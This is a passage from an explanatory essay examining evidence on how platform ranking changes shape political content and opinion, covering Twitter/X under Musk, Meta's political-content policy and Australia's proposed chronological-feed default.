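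The shift in opinion came from people who stayed on Twitter after the sale. Sorting people by their use in 2021 was essential because liberals were more likely to leave. Comparing Twitter's 2021 users with its 2024 users would have shown a move to the right even if nobody had changed their mind.

The shift was largest for race and economic fairness. It also appeared for the war in Ukraine, but not for climate, immigration or abortion. Serlin and Yorgason point out that this pattern broadly matches Musk's views. The pattern might also reflect which subjects became prominent on the platform, but the surveys recorded people's opinions and did not track what they saw in their feeds.

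King's College London's press release *Study examines impact of billionaire's social media acquisition on political views* (2026) attributes the shift to platform changes, including altered algorithms and greater prominence for paying accounts. The survey can't support such a specific explanation because it estimates the combined effect of everything that happened on Twitter after the sale, including the return of banned accounts and the departure of liberals who used to post. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, which switched X's ranked feed on and off, is better evidence that ranking contributed.

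### Two sudden rises in Musk's reach

Short periods help to separate the effect of ranking from that of the user base, which rarely changes much in three days. Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, studied 13 to 16 February 2023, in the month when Musk announced adjustments to Twitter's ranking. Views of his tweets rose to about four standard deviations above their level in the first week of the month. Views of President Biden's tweets, used as a comparison, showed no such rise.

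The researchers also measured the number of likes, replies and other reactions per view. This rate did not change for Musk's tweets. More people reacted because more people saw the tweets, which is what Hogg and Lerman's formula predicts when visibility rises and appeal stays the same. A surge of interest in Musk could also have raised his views, but it would probably have made viewers more likely to react too.

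It is less clear whether the boost changed what people discussed. On other platforms, words from Musk's tweets spread more in posts about him than they had the week before, by 70% on Instagram and 62% on Facebook. The 10% rise on Reddit was not statistically significant. But Musk was tweeting about the algorithm while news outlets were reporting on it, so he and the outlets would have used some of the same words even if his tweets had reached no extra readers. The boost did lead people on Twitter to discuss the boost, and use of the hashtag #BlockElon rose more than tenfold.

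A rise in views of Musk's posts in July 2024 is much harder to interpret. Graham and Andrejevic, two media researchers in Australia, compared his account with those of other prominent political figures from January to October. From mid-July, views of his posts rose by 138%, compared with 57% for the other accounts, so the ratio of his views to theirs rose by about half.

The rise began around 13 July, the day a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally and Musk endorsed Trump, as Gizmodo reports. Comparing Musk's account with the others can correct for a general surge in political interest after the shooting, but not for the extra interest in Musk because of his endorsement. Likes on his posts rose by 186% and retweets by 238%, both more than views, so likes per view increased by about 20% and retweets per view by about 42%, unlike in February 2023. X may still have boosted his account, but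 his audience had apparently also become keener. Tech Policy Press rightly describes the findings as preliminary.

Both studies followed individual accounts. If Musk mostly posts about politics, boosting his account will increase the share of politics in people's feeds, but neither study measured the increase.

### Meta turns politics down, then up

Meta is the clearest example of a company trying to change a topic's share of what people see. In February 2021 it announced that it would test showing less political content in Facebook's feed, first with a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and then in the United States. It said that politics made up about 6% of what people saw. Later that year, it began to give less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. The same kind of change moved the tax argument below the tomato photo in the scoring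 example, but Meta applied it only to political posts.

The Wall Street Journal (2023), in *Facebook Wanted Out of Politics. It Was Messier Than Anyone Expected*, reported from internal documents that politics had fallen from 6% of views around the 2020 election to less than 3%. This is politics' share of what users saw, and it halved after the company set out to reduce it. However, some of the fall would have happened anyway. People had less politics to post about after the presidential election, and if users were watching more entertainment videos, politics would have become a smaller share of a larger total. Comparing 2020 with 2022 can't separate these causes from the effect of the ranking change, but Meta's first tests could, because they changed the ranking for some users and not others at the same time.

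The 6% also can't be compared directly with the 13.5% that Guess and colleagues found on Facebook in autumn 2020, because their participants used Facebook more than most people and the two figures are based on different definitions of political content. Treating 13.5% as the "before" figure and 3% as the "after" figure would greatly exaggerate the policy's effect.

According to the Journal, one of Meta's stronger measures to reduce political content cut views of publishers that Meta considered high quality more than views of outlets that users trusted less. A policy aimed at a topic can therefore also change the mix of sources people see on that topic.

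In February 2024, Meta extended the approach to Instagram and Threads, which would no longer recommend political posts from accounts people didn't follow unless they asked for them. On 7 January 2025, Meta said it would bring political content back to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, with more personalisation. The same announcement ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on speech about immigration and gender. Trump returned to office less than two weeks later. Any rise in political content on Facebook that month could have come from the ranking change, the new speech rules or the inauguration.

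Personalisation also means that an average across all users may hide most of the change. Suppose political enthusiasts account for a tenth of viewing, and politics rises from 10% to 25% of what they watch but stays at 2% for everyone else. The overall share rises by only 1.5 points, from 2.8% to 4.3%. To detect the enthusiasts' increase, researchers would need separate figures for groups of users defined by interests recorded before January 2025.

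### Australia's proposed default

A change planned in Australia could provide a better test. The government wants to make chronological feeds the default and have users opt into ranked ones, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*. The rule would change the default ranking for a whole country without changing the owner. Because researchers know about it in advance, they could recruit people in Australia and a similar country, such as New Zealand, and record their feeds for several months before and after the switch.

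Researchers would have to keep everyone in the comparison, including Australians who opt back into the ranked feed. Suppose politics makes up 20% of the ranked feed and 25% of the chronological one, and 60% of viewing returns to ranking. The average share of politics would then rise from 20% to only 22%, so the effect of the rule would be two points even though the effect of the feed is five. Comparing Australians who opted back in with those who didn't would not reliably measure either effect, because people would have chosen their own feeds.

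The audience would not stay fixed for long. Hutchinson notes that Meta and other platforms say engagement always declines when people use chronological feeds. Some groups may cut back more than others. Australia also barred under-16s from major platforms in December 2025, so the baseline period should begin after those accounts had gone.

Even a clean result would not show what happens when a whole platform abandons ranking, because Australians follow many accounts abroad whose owners would still be writing for ranked feeds. Changes in what people post would probably appear first in mainly Australian subjects, such as state politics or Australian rules football, where most writers and readers would have the new default.
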